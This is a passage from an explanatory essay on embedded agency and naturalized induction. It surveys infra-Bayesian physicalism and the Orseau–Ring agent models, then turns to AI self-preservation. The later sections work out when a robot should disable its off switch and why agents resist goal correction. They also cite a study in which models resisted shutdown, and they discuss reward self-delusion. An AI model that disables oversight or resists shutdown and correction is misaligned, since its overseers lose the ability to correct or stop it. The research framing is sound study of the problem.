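All of this assumes that there is a fact about which part of the world is doing Cai's reasoning. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Naturalized induction*, suspects that there isn't. He thinks claims about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm can't be objectively true or false, since there seems to be no way to test them. If the inner workings matter to what a process experiences, checking that its results match a program's output isn't enough to show that it implements that program. For example, merge sort and insertion sort, two standard ways to put a list in order, always produce the same output but work quite differently inside.

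A good deal can depend on the answer. In one of Oesterheld's examples there are two possible worlds, each with an agent in a room with a button. The button does 1 unit of good in one world and 50 units of harm in the other. You know that the agent in the good world is an instance of you. If the agent in the bad world is one too, and the worlds are equally likely, pressing the button is worth

$$\tfrac12\times 1-\tfrac12\times 50=-24.5$$

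and you should leave it alone. If that agent isn't you, your own existence proves that you are in the good world, and pressing gains you 1.

The same thing could happen to Cai. Suppose a robot of exactly Cai's design stands on an empty floor in one possible world, and a robot that does the same computations by a different method stands under a loose anvil in another. Both receive the percepts that Cai is receiving. If the robot under the anvil counts as Cai, Cai should assign a probability of one half to its colors being about to end. If it doesn't count, Cai can ignore the anvil, because seeing anything at all rules out that world. Cai could know every physical detail of both worlds and still not know which answer to give.

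Oesterheld's odd way around this is to have the agent pretend that it is an extra, nonphysical agent added to every possible world, which he calls a logical zombie. The agent considers only how events in the world correlate with the zombie's decisions, and never asks which machine it is. It gives up the button in the example even if the bad world obviously contains nothing like it. Oesterheld stresses that the zombie is a useful fiction, and he isn't sure what to make of the idea. His approach deals with the problem of dualism by having the agent act as a dualist on purpose. Because the agent pretends to stand outside every world, it has no end of its own to predict, but it can still predict that an anvil will leave fewer machines whose behavior matches its decisions.

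Supporters of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole rule for turning inputs into actions, had already made a related suggestion in the comments on Bensinger's essay *Solomonoff Cartesianism* (2014). One of them pointed out that people often use mathematical facts to predict physical events. For example, Fermat's last theorem implies that a computer searching for counterexamples to it will never find one. What a decision procedure outputs is also a mathematical fact, so an agent can ask what would follow in the world if its procedure gave one output or another. The agent may be unsure which machines run its procedure, just as one may be unsure whether a computer is really searching for counterexamples. On this view, agents and their experiences don't need bridges of their own. A second supporter suggested that such an agent would foresee the anvil's effect by looking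 through its model of the world for everything that depends on its output and seeing that much less does after the impact.

The main reply in that discussion was that this restates the hardest part, since the agent still has to recognize which processes in a universe are equivalent to itself, and nobody had said how. The reply also raised the problem of adding a sensor. A rule for turning inputs into actions has a fixed list of inputs, which doesn't include the new sensor. With bridge hypotheses, an AI could come to treat any event in its memory as an observation, including signals from a newly added part.

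Oesterheld grants that many cases are uncontroversial, such as a world of only rocks, which contains no agents. A robot flattened by an anvil is much closer to a rock than to a working robot, so people who disagree about merge sort can still agree that its perceptions have ended. They are more likely to disagree about a modified machine that still works. Bensinger worried that a set of bridges might suit one kind of brain well but fail to predict what the brain's owner would experience after extending its visual system onto new hardware.

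## Has anyone turned naturalized reasoning into a working theory?

Bensinger described the beliefs he wanted a naturalized reasoner to have but gave no formula for one. Two pairs of researchers have tried to supply a formula. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, defines the best program to install in a world that can read it, alter it, run it and destroy it. Late in 2021, Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, and Alexander Appel defined an agent that searches its picture of the world for places where its own program is running. Both theories can describe a robot that an anvil has crushed, but neither yet guarantees that a robot could learn to expect this from evidence it can gather without being destroyed.

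### Agents that share their memory with the world

Orseau and Ring began with Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving more weight to simple ones. AIXI gets the top score, but no computer can run it. To make the measure more realistic, Orseau and Ring limited the agent's time and memory and let it rewrite itself. At each step, the agent's program must output both an action and the program that will run at the next step.

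Their "space-embedded" agent also keeps its code and memory inside the environment. The program proposes a successor, and the environment returns the actual successor, which may be quite different. For example, a robot might propose a successor that remembers where the anvil hangs, and get back one whose memory was wiped by a magnet. Because the environment can write anything into the agent's memory, including camera images, the model doesn't need separate channels for actions and percepts.

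If an anvil breaks this robot's camera, the environment writes static into the memory where it used to write images. If the anvil breaks the memory, the environment returns a garbled program, so the robot can lose its memories and its goals. Even then the robot keeps computing, because the model still runs its program on an imaginary machine that has unlimited computing power and sits outside the world, where nothing can break it.

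Orseau and Ring wrote that such an agent could predict changes to its own code and memory, such as people giving it new sensors or more efficient code, and that AIXI can't do this even in principle. They were right about the code but overstated the claim about sensors. If AIXI's best hypothesis predicts its observations from the signal on a camera's wire, AIXI could predict the images that a better camera would send down the same wire.

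They also found that no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments of this kind. For any agent, there is an environment that checks for that agent's code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, but gives every other agent 1.

### Agents that the world computes

Orseau and Ring then removed the outside machine, so that the environment itself runs the agent. The best program to install is now

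$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

where the value *V* is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here π₁ is the program the designers install, and πₜ is whatever that part of the world contains at a later step *t*. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each possible content, given everything the same part contained before. The utility *u* scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and γ is the weight of each step, with the weights adding up to 1. The designers choose from the set Π of programs at most *l̃* bits long. Without this limit the best program might be infinitely long, because nobody knows at the start which world it will face. The agent may outgrow the limit once it is running.

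The formula contains no percepts and no actions. The designers make the only real choice when they pick π₁, and the environment computes everything after that.

One of the paper's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square block of cells, and its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting block whose heart survives longest on average, and with enough cells it may need sophisticated ways to detect and avoid gliders.

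The workshop robot allows a simpler calculation. Suppose a loose anvil has a 10% chance of landing at each step on the spot where the robot starts, and the steps after installation have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A program that stands still is worth

$$0.45+0.45^2+0.45^3+\cdots=\frac{0.45}{0.55}\approx0.82$$

A program that walks away during the first step runs the risk only once, so it is worth 0.9, and the designers should install it.

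The walker may consist of two lines of code that always move the robot to the left. It needn't have beliefs about anvils or anything else. The formula ranks starting programs from the designers' point of view and contains no rule for how a program should draw inferences from evidence. Orseau and Ring considered this a strength because it let them avoid the puzzles of an agent that reasons about itself. The best program will deal with those puzzles only as far as doing so helps it.

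In this theory, a broken camera is a change in some of the bits. No percept has to follow, so the theory has no counterpart to AIXI's bridge axiom. But the theory doesn't mark the changed bits as a camera or identify when the robot died. The boundary between agent and environment may soon blur, and designers may define the agent's later contents to cover the whole world. Orseau and Ring list what it means for an agent to live and die among the questions their framework raises but doesn't answer.

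One advantage of leaving the inference to the designers is that, because ρ describes physical contents, they can check part of it by crushing a spare robot and examining the remains, which the robot can't do with itself. But they have to know a lot about ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it, since it represents the universe we live in. Even with a perfect ρ, a limit of 1,000 bits leaves more than 10^301 starting programs to compare.

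Wyeth and Hutter grant that the theory seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes "so few assumptions". This complaint is fair for the anvil problem, at least, because the problem is about what an agent should expect and the theory leaves that open.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, also model the agent as a region of a grid like the Game of Life, but they give it separate cells for its inputs, outputs and internal state. They proved that it is equivalent to an ordinary agent facing a separate environment if, over some fixed number of steps, the only outside cells that can affect its internal state are its input cells. An anvil violates this condition because it reaches the memory without going through the camera. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which the Cartesian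 picture is accurate, but no rule for what the agent should expect when the condition fails. The agent's objective is behavior that is complex but predictable from its past, and the paper doesn't study damage.

### Why Kosoy and Appel gave up single probabilities

Kosoy and Appel wanted the agent itself to describe the world from outside. Kosoy explained why in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), using the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, so that every pixel goes black. A Cartesian agent may then take seriously the idea that ordinary physics holds only until all the pixels are black, and that some constant of nature then changes. The clause "all the pixels are black" takes few bits to state in terms of the agent's percepts, but far more in terms of particles, because it would have to pick out one particular camera. A crushed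 camera may go black too, so a Cartesian agent could give a fair amount of probability to very strange ideas about what happens next.

Kosoy also worries about the length of the rules that translate physics into pixels. Beings in some simpler universe might simulate the robot's life and record its percepts somewhere easy to describe. If that makes the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter, a Cartesian prior favors it by about 10^30 to 1. Under this hypothesis, the simulators choose what the robot sees after the anvil lands, and they might use that power to make it do something irreversible.

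The theory that Kosoy and Appel built is called infra-Bayesian physicalism. The "infra-Bayesian" part replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. An agent that is part of the world can't hold a complete description of it, so the truth usually isn't among its hypotheses, and the standard guarantees for Bayesian learners no longer apply. (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles instead.)

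In Kosoy's example, the even-numbered bits in a stream follow a pattern. An agent may have the right hypothesis about those bits but treat the odd-numbered ones as fair coin flips when only a third of them are 1s. That mistake may prevent it from ever learning the pattern in the even bits. A set of distributions can instead include every way the odd bits might behave. The agent then plans for the worst case in the set, and if the truth is in the set, it can expect to do at least as well as in that worst case.

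### Finding one's own program in the world

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs. The physical part describes possible histories of the world without taking any agent's point of view. The other part assigns an output to every program in some collection. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later post on the theory, uses the example of 7 × 9. In one "computational universe" the answer is 63 and in another it is 42, and an agent that hasn't done the multiplication may not know which is right.

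The two parts can be linked. In one possible hypothesis, for example, the number on a calculator's screen always matches the output of the multiplying program. The agent starts with many possible links and narrows them down with evidence, so nobody has to tell it which machines run which programs.

The *bridge transform* takes a joint belief of this kind and determines which programs the world runs by testing whether each program's output makes any physical difference. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own program with a red room as the input, and compares a world in which the program outputs "lift the left hand" with one in which it outputs "lift the right hand". If the two worlds differ physically, some machine in them is running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the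 agent will see a red room.

The agent therefore uses its source code where Bensinger's Cai used a bridge hypothesis. It looks for its own program in the physical world and expects whatever input the program is receiving there, so it doesn't need a separate rule to translate voltages into colors.

The smallest case has one program with a one-bit output. Suppose our robot has just seen the anvil start to fall. Its program will now output 0 to raise the left arm or 1 to raise the right, and the agent treats the output as completely open. Let *p*₀(*x*) and *p*₁(*x*) be the probabilities of a physical outcome *x* under each output. Kosoy and Appel proved that the highest probability the agent can give to the program not running is

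$$1-\tfrac12\sum_x\bigl|p_0(x)-p_1(x)\bigr|$$

which measures how much the two distributions overlap.

| Situation | Result if the output is 0 | Result if the output is 1 | Highest probability of not running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The anvil misses | Left arm up | Right arm up | 0% |
| The anvil has an even chance of hitting first | Left arm up or scrap, 50% each | Right arm up or scrap, 50% each | 50% |
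| The anvil is certain to hit first | Scrap | Scrap | 100% |

To represent this, the transform attaches a set of outputs to each physical outcome. The set {0} means that the world has settled the output as 0, so the program has run. The set {0, 1} means that nothing in the world depends on the output, so the program hasn't run.

A combination of output, set and physical outcome passes the test only if the original hypothesis still allows the result when the output is changed to any other in the set and everything else stays the same. For example, with the output 0, the set {0, 1} and a raised left arm, changing the output to 1 gives a robot that chose its right arm but raised its left. The hypothesis rules this out when the anvil misses, so the combination fails. If the outcome is a pile of scrap instead, changing the output to 1 still gives a pile of scrap, which the hypothesis allows when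 the anvil is certain to hit. This combination passes, so the agent can now treat "my program is not running here" as a possible state of affairs.

The theory can also distinguish a broken sensor from a broken robot. If the anvil hits only the camera, the processor keeps running the program with static as its input, so the agent expects to see static. If the anvil hits the processor, the world runs the program on the history up to the impact but never on a longer history.

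Filan asked whether sleep or general anesthesia would interrupt the agent's existence in this theory. Kosoy answered that it depends on whether the agent's sequence of actions and observations continues from the same point. So a robot that someone switches off at night has one unbroken history if it continues from the same point when switched on in the morning.

The number of copies doesn't matter either. Kosoy doubts that copies can be counted, and asks whether a server that computes every byte twice to catch errors contains one copy of a program or two. If a backup computer receives the same signals as the robot's processor, the program keeps running after an anvil crushes the processor, and the agent survives. The theory has a similar answer to Oesterheld's puzzle about merge sort and insertion sort. The transform depends only on outputs, so two methods that provably always give the same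 result count as the same program.

### The monotonicity condition

The pile of scrap also passes the test with the set {0}. An output of 1 is outside the set, so changing the output to 1 doesn't count, and nothing rules the combination out. The bridge transform can therefore establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't.

Kosoy defends this by arguing that any description of the world may be too coarse. What looks like scrap might contain, at a finer level of detail, something that performs the computation. She told Filan that, for all the agent knows, things below the level of quantum fields could encode suffering people.

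This limits what the agent can want. It plans for the worst case, so if it wanted a certain program not to run, it would always have to assume that the program was running anyway. Kosoy and Appel therefore required the agent's loss, the quantity it tries to keep low, to satisfy

$$L(\alpha)\le L(\alpha')\quad\text{whenever}\quad\alpha\subseteq\alpha'$$

where α and α′ are sets of computational universes that fit the same physical world. A smaller set means that the world has settled more outputs, so the condition says that running more programs never makes things worse. They called it the monotonicity principle. They also proved that an agent with any other loss would get the same results as one with a certain monotone loss, so designers gain nothing by ignoring the condition.

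The agent can therefore never be sure that the anvil will end it, but it has to rank the end of everything it cares about as the worst outcome. Because it also plans for the worst case, it acts as if the scrap left behind would compute nothing.

For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel's formula scores an early death as if every remaining step had gone as badly as possible. Suppose a robot expects to live 100 steps and can lose between 0 and 1 at each. If an anvil destroys it after 60 steps, when it has lost 12, its total loss is 12 + 40 = 52. If it survives and loses 0.9 at every remaining step, its total loss is 12 + 36 = 48. The robot therefore never prefers to be destroyed, however much pain it faces. The same is true of Wyeth and Hutter's agent that treats missing probability as ignorance.

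Kosoy calls the principle "the weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. Filan gave the example of two programs, one a happy man enjoying life and the other a person who wishes he didn't exist. A monotone agent can't welcome the first and regret the second. Most people can, and many would say that some possible worlds are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel wondered whether this is because people aren't perfect physicalists. They also suggested that no agent can be certain that death is final, because it hasn't died before. A preference for death over the worst possible life might then reflect some belief in an afterlife.

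The loss is also unusual because it depends on computations instead of percepts. This lets a machine go on caring about a dam after an accident blinds it. But the machine's goal has to be for the world to run certain programs, such as a model of a valley where the dam holds. Kosoy accepts that a simulation of the dam would then be worth as much to the agent as the dam itself, though engineers who wanted to protect a real valley might not.

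### Allowing a program to stop

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the monotonicity condition by changing the transform. The original transform keeps every combination that passes the test. The new "conservative" transform starts from the combinations that leave as much unsettled as possible, so a program counts as running only if the hypothesis requires it to. For the pile of scrap, the new transform keeps the set {0, 1} and drops the set {0}. The agent can now be certain that its program won't run after the impact, and its designers can choose where it ranks that outcome.

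The drawback is that the conservative transform loses the original's guarantee that an agent narrowing its hypothesis never adds a new possibility about which programs are running. The post gives a small counterexample that fits the robot well. Suppose the agent has concluded that its program isn't running in the scrap, and then learns by pure calculation that the program would have output 0. The combination of output 1 and scrap is no longer possible, so the set {0, 1} fails the test. Only {0} is left, and the transform now counts the program as running.

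This makes some sense, because whoever did the calculation ran the program or something equivalent. Rough knowledge doesn't have the same effect, since it doesn't determine the exact output. Still, an agent that was certain its program had stopped can lose that certainty without learning anything new about the scrap.

Kosoy thinks part of the old principle will survive in any theory of how such agents learn. An agent can learn that a program is running by seeing its effects, but it can't confidently learn that a program isn't running anywhere. The conservative transform lets the agent believe in its own end, but the belief will depend heavily on the hypothesis it started with.

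### What the theory can't yet do

Kosoy and Appel proved that the original transform leaves the agent's beliefs about physics and outputs unchanged, and that applying it a second time adds no information. They also showed that, under some conditions, translating ordinary Cartesian hypotheses into their framework leaves the agent's expected loss unchanged. A physicalist agent can therefore behave like a Cartesian one in a world with a fixed boundary between agent and environment. These results cover finite collections of programs and physical states.

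The agent must know its own source code. A program can obtain this with a standard trick, but AIXI can't because it is uncomputable. The hypothesis that the world is running AIXI on a certain input would be infinitely long, so AIXI can't discover physicalism this way. Kosoy told Filan that some Cartesian agents might discover it if they had a computer on which they could run a short version of themselves.

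The agent must also be able to trust its memory. Someone could run its program on a false record, and if the agent had to allow for this, it could never be sure of anything it had learned. Kosoy and Appel's agent therefore takes responsibility for a choice only if the world has also run its program at every earlier point in the history it remembers. This rule lets the agent disregard simulations of itself with false memories, but it gives no guidance to a robot whose memory has been damaged by an anvil. The theory handles destruction better than damage, as does Martin and colleagues' definition of death.

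No one has shown how to run the full theory on a realistic machine. Kosoy expects the difficulty to depend on the prior, as it does for other learning agents. With a prior like Solomonoff's, the agent is uncomputable, and with a bounded version it is computable but extremely slow. The bridge transform adds more computation because it operates on sets of computational universes. Ten programs with one-bit outputs give 1,024 such universes, which form about 10^308 sets. Researchers have built a first infra-Bayesian learning agent, but it handles only stateless problems, in which actions have no lasting consequences.

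Nobody has proved any guarantee about how well the agent would learn, even with unlimited computing power. In 2022 Kosoy said that she and Appel hadn't proved any bounds on its losses, though she expected some simple ones to hold. For example, if a harmless experiment can reveal which world the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Dimming Cai's sensor is such an experiment, unlike dropping an anvil on Cai. Three years later, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still described the missing theory of learning as the biggest gap in the framework.

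Irreversible actions make such a theory especially hard to build. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, a certain first move leads to the best possible results forever and any other first move leads to the worst. In the other, the results are reversed. No policy can do well in both worlds, because the agent must make its first move before it has any evidence about which world it is in. If that move is to pull the anvil down, a robot with the correct theory of its hardware could avoid the mistake only if its prior, or something it had learned safely, already favored the right world.

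## Does foreseeing its own destruction make a reasoner protect itself?

A robot that is certain an anvil is about to destroy it will step aside only if its destruction would set back one of its goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2016) combines the belief and the goal in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*: if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it will play none once someone turns it off, it should try to stay on. A Cartesian agent may not believe that it can be destroyed. Even a naturalized reasoner that understands its hardware perfectly may have no goal that its destruction would set back, or may have one that its destruction would serve. For example, subtracting 1 from every reward can make death the best option for an agent that used to avoid it.

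### What Cai's sensor is worth

Bensinger gives naturalized Cai, the robot made of tiles, the goal of turning as many tiles gray as possible. Suppose it has 100 actions left. While its sensor works, 90% of its actions add a gray tile and 10% remove one. Each action gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 gray tiles on average, so 100 actions gain 80. If an anvil smashes the sensor, Cai can still move its motor but has to guess. Half of its actions then add a gray tile and half remove one, so it gains nothing on average.

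The sensor is therefore worth 80 tiles to Cai, although nobody programmed it to value sensors. If dodging the anvil takes 5 actions that would otherwise gain 4 tiles, Cai should dodge whenever the chance of a hit is above 4 in 80, or 5%. But it should give up the sensor for a certain gain of 81 tiles, or of just 9 tiles if it has only 10 actions left.

These figures assume that Cai is sure its colors depend on the sensor tile. After the three tests with the dimmer, it gave that bridge hypothesis a probability of 27/28, which makes the expected loss about 77 tiles. Cartesian Cai may expect equally informative colors after the anvil lands, and in that case it would give up its sensor for a single tile.

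Bensinger adds the condition that Cai must believe it is better than chance at pursuing its goal. More generally, its continued operation has to help achieve that goal. Suppose Cai gives off heat that whitens one gray tile per step for as long as it runs. Cai then loses a net 0.2 tiles per step on average, or 20 over its remaining life. If it can't stop the heat any other way, Cai should prefer that the anvil destroy it.

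Cai can value its other parts in the same way. If its motor jammed, it would end up with 80 fewer gray tiles, the same loss as from a smashed sensor. If a pill made it forget which commands turn tiles gray, and it needed 20 actions to relearn them, it would end up with 16 fewer. Damage to the part that stores its goal could be much worse. If a pill made Cai want white tiles instead, its sensor and its skill would still work, so 90% of its actions would remove a gray tile and it would finish with 80 fewer gray tiles than it started with. That is 160 tiles worse than taking no pill and 80 worse than losing the sensor, so Cai's present goal should lead it to prefer the anvil to this pill.

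### Do most goals favor survival?

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of a talk he gave on 3 March 2008, illustrates them with a chess robot that resists anyone who tries to unplug it. On 15 March 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head.

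The two claims are compatible because Omohundro's robot knows that it will play no chess once it is off, whereas Yudkowsky's AIXI has no such belief. Omohundro would expect an advanced system to acquire that belief, because the drives he lists include one to model its own operation. But wanting a better self-model helps an agent only if its hypotheses can express one.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro extends the argument to a system's data and hardware. The system would store redundant copies of its data in different places and build defenses against intruders. It might also copy itself, which would make the loss of any one copy less serious. He still expects each copy to protect itself, because it will be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment.

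The loss from Cai's destruction depends on what would replace it. If an equally good spare robot took over at once, no tiles would be lost. If the spare made the right move 95% of the time, it would gain 90 tiles to Cai's 80, and Cai should give way to it. But if Cai thinks there is an even chance that an equally skilled spare secretly wants white tiles, the spare's expected gain is zero, and Cai's destruction would lose the full 80 tiles. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* bases its case for self-preservation on the same comparison, arguing that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its goals.

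Omohundro also calls the utility function, which measures how much a system values each outcome, the system's "most precious part". He allows some exceptions, such as a defeated military system that might accept new goals preserving some of its old ones if the alternative is destruction. Cai would likewise accept a change that halved its gain to 40 tiles if the only alternative was an anvil.

The number of goals that favor survival depends on how they are counted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues on agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown because they can't reach any other state afterward. If an agent can stay forever in a left room, a right room or a shutdown state, and its designers assign the three rewards at random, shutdown has the highest reward only a third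 of the time. Adding more rooms lowers that fraction.

But designers don't choose goals at random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found a bias toward keeping one's desires and another toward keeping one's options open, but none toward survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he would give no "better than even odds" that an agent's choices will promote its own survival. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that a system may have several goals, and that surviving could help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Cai is an easy case because it has a single goal, knows how well it can pursue that goal, and usually has no replacement.

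### An agent whose only task is to survive

Cai would give up its sensor for 81 tiles, but some agents would not give up theirs for any number. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what happens when an agent can control its own inputs and its environment can rewrite its program. Ring and Orseau published their theory of an agent computed by the world a year later.

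They put a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. This is a device that runs any program the agent gives it and can replace the incoming percepts with whatever the agent likes. At first, nothing can harm the agent. A reward-seeking agent will then program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of *r̄* without the box, it will use the box at the latest once it thinks the chance that such a box exists is above

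$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

which is about 67% if *r̄* is 0.5.

Ring and Orseau then move the agent's program into the environment, which can read and change it. The computer that runs the program stays outside the environment, as in their later "space-embedded" model. They compare four kinds of agent with a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

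| Agent | What it seeks | Use of the box while safe | Behavior once the world can rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | High rewards | Constant | The same as the survival agent's |
| Goal-seeking | To reach one goal soon | Fakes success | May find a safe place first, then fake success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Makes its inputs predictable | Similar to the survival agent's, but it may blind itself |
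| Knowledge-seeking | To learn about its environment | Avoids constant use | Protects its program so that it can keep learning |

For the reward-seeking agent, the argument becomes exact in a special case where the world can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0. The best policy earns a reward of 1 at every step while the original program is intact, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton has taken over, so maximizing reward is the same task as surviving. Unlike with Cai, no offer of more reward could induce this agent to give up its program, because it already receives the maximum.

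The agent would have no reason to protect its program if the simpleton left the box reporting 1, because the reward would keep coming. The agent also has to see real information about the world alongside its fake rewards, or it couldn't detect threats. The exact result covers only an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave the same way in the limit, but they call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they lack proofs for some of them. A Cartesian agent could learn to use the box, which changes only its percepts, and still see no reason to guard its program.

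The other agents face harder choices. A goal-seeking agent might hide, eliminate threats or negotiate before it starts using the box. A prediction-seeking agent needs information about the world to stay safe, but every observation it fails to predict counts as a failure. The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from box outputs it wrote itself, so it keeps interacting with the real environment. Ring and Orseau thought it might be the best model for a general AI, although the threat of death makes it more timid.

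Even the survival agent can be too cautious. In one environment, a certain action erases the agent's program for one step, after which the environment restores it. After some point, the agent never tries that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful for survival.

### When an agent leaves its goals alone

In Ring and Orseau's exact result, the environment rewrites the agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite themselves. At every step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The researchers wanted to know when Omohundro's drive to preserve one's goals would appear.

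The answer depends on how the agent evaluates its future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the goal it will have at that step. An "ignorant" agent uses its current goal but assumes it will keep its current policy even if it modifies itself. A "realistic" agent also uses its current goal but predicts how its modified self will behave.

Suppose Cai can give itself a new goal that awards 1 point for every action, whatever the action does. With no reason to prefer gray tiles, the new Cai would act at random. The three versions of Cai would value the choice as follows:

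| Version of Cai | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 80 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 80 | 80 |
| Realistic | 80 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and can use it to set its utility to 1 permanently. A hedonistic program would do so at once and, in the worst case, would then aim only to survive so that it kept receiving that score. A realistic program would leave the bug alone, because the modified program would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Designers therefore don't have to add a penalty for self-modification that might also have prevented useful changes such as faster code.

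Everitt and colleagues write that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense. Such an agent assigns the same value to damaging its circuits as to leaving them alone. This supports the milder version of the anvil problem, in which AIXI doesn't care about the anvil, more than Yudkowsky's version, in which AIXI reaches for it. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent could know about self-modification and still plan as if it made no difference, much as Joint AIXI ignores the errors it predicts.

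The theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each modification will do, whereas a physical robot would have to learn this. It also covers only changes the agent makes to itself. A realistic agent protects whatever goal it started with, so it would resist if its designers tried to correct a mistake in that goal. It might also turn itself into an agent that no longer explores, because exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

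### A blind spot as a fuse

Under *Bridge Collapse*, a commenter called Adele_L wondered whether the Cartesian blind spot could make AI safer. In one scenario, a Cartesian AI wants more computing power and notices a powerful computer it can easily access. It starts to reprogram the computer for its own purposes and destroys itself, because it was running on that computer. The blind spot would then stop the AI from gaining more computing power. Adele_L also suggested asking such an AI to design a better version of itself, switching it off, and checking the design before building it. Switching it off should be easier with a Cartesian AI. Another commenter, jsalvatier, thought people could confine an AI more easily if it couldn't see why confinement was a problem.

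Bensinger replied that a Cartesian AI meant to improve itself would probably break, because it has no hypotheses about changes to itself. Its programmers would have to make most of the improvements, and progress would slow as the design approached the limits of human understanding. He was more worried that Cartesian AIs would never become generally intelligent than that they would be dangerous. Careful researchers might spend years on them while less careful people built a dangerous AI by faster, cruder methods.

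Yudkowsky thought that Hutter's approach was already fairly close to a clean theory of naturalistic AI with unlimited computing power, but wouldn't work as a foundation. An AI that rewrites itself in an ad hoc way has no stable properties that anyone can specify in advance. To rewrite itself reliably, an AI needs a model of how it works, which a Cartesian agent lacks.

Bensinger also said at first that a Cartesian agent would care only about patterns in its percepts. Adele_L objected that it could have a model of the world and want more paperclips in that world, and Bensinger agreed. But he expected such an agent to make strange mistakes. It might alter its camera to show paperclips and believe it had created real ones. He didn't understand these mistakes well enough to anticipate them, and thought researchers might develop a naturalized design in the time it would take to make a Cartesian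 one predictable.

The fuse has other weaknesses. It works only if the AI happens to seize its own computer, and the AI might take over a thousand others first. The fuse might also stop working without anyone noticing. An AI like hardened AIXI could learn from harmless tampering to leave its own computer alone.

The idea about switching AIXI off is more promising. If AIXI came to favor a program that skips over power cuts, it would expect to lose nothing by being switched off. But it would resist if it favored a program that predicts endless zeros, and the designers might not know which program it favored.

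### The off switch

Naturalized Cai can understand its off switch the same way it understands anvils. Suppose the engineers may switch it off halfway through its 100 actions, which would make it lose 40 tiles. If it can use 5 actions to disable the switch, losing 4 tiles, it should do so whenever the chance that they will use the switch is above 10%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 current models in *SurvAIval* and found that AI agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of episodes.

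Cai protects itself without placing any intrinsic value on its own existence. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, proposes that an AI should value its continued operation only for what it adds to its goal. Cai already does, since it counts only tiles, and it still disables the switch.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that the problem is general. Under assumptions that Thorstad mostly accepts, an agent that can influence its shutdown button will prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what an agent can learn when people ask it to stop. If the engineers ask Cai to shut down, it might suspect that running is doing hidden damage, say 200 tiles' worth, and it should comply if it thinks the chance is above 40%. Requests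 are therefore useful, but only if Cai trusts the engineers' judgment and cares about that kind of damage. It would have no reason to comply if they asked it to stop because they had changed their minds about gray tiles.

Some designers have deliberately tried to make agents ignore only the possibility of being interrupted. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked on agents that people can interrupt safely. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that such an agent should learn the policy that would be best if it were never interrupted again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) illustrates the problem with a robot whose route runs through a corridor where people sometimes stop it. The robot can disable the interruptions by stepping on a button.

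Q-learning, a standard learning method, evaluates each action as if the best available actions will follow, so interruptions don't affect its estimates and it has no reason to use the button to disable them. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from the actions actually taken, so it takes interruptions into account and may learn to disable them. The assumption that makes Q-learning safe here is much the same as the one that leads Joint AIXI to enter the radioactive room.

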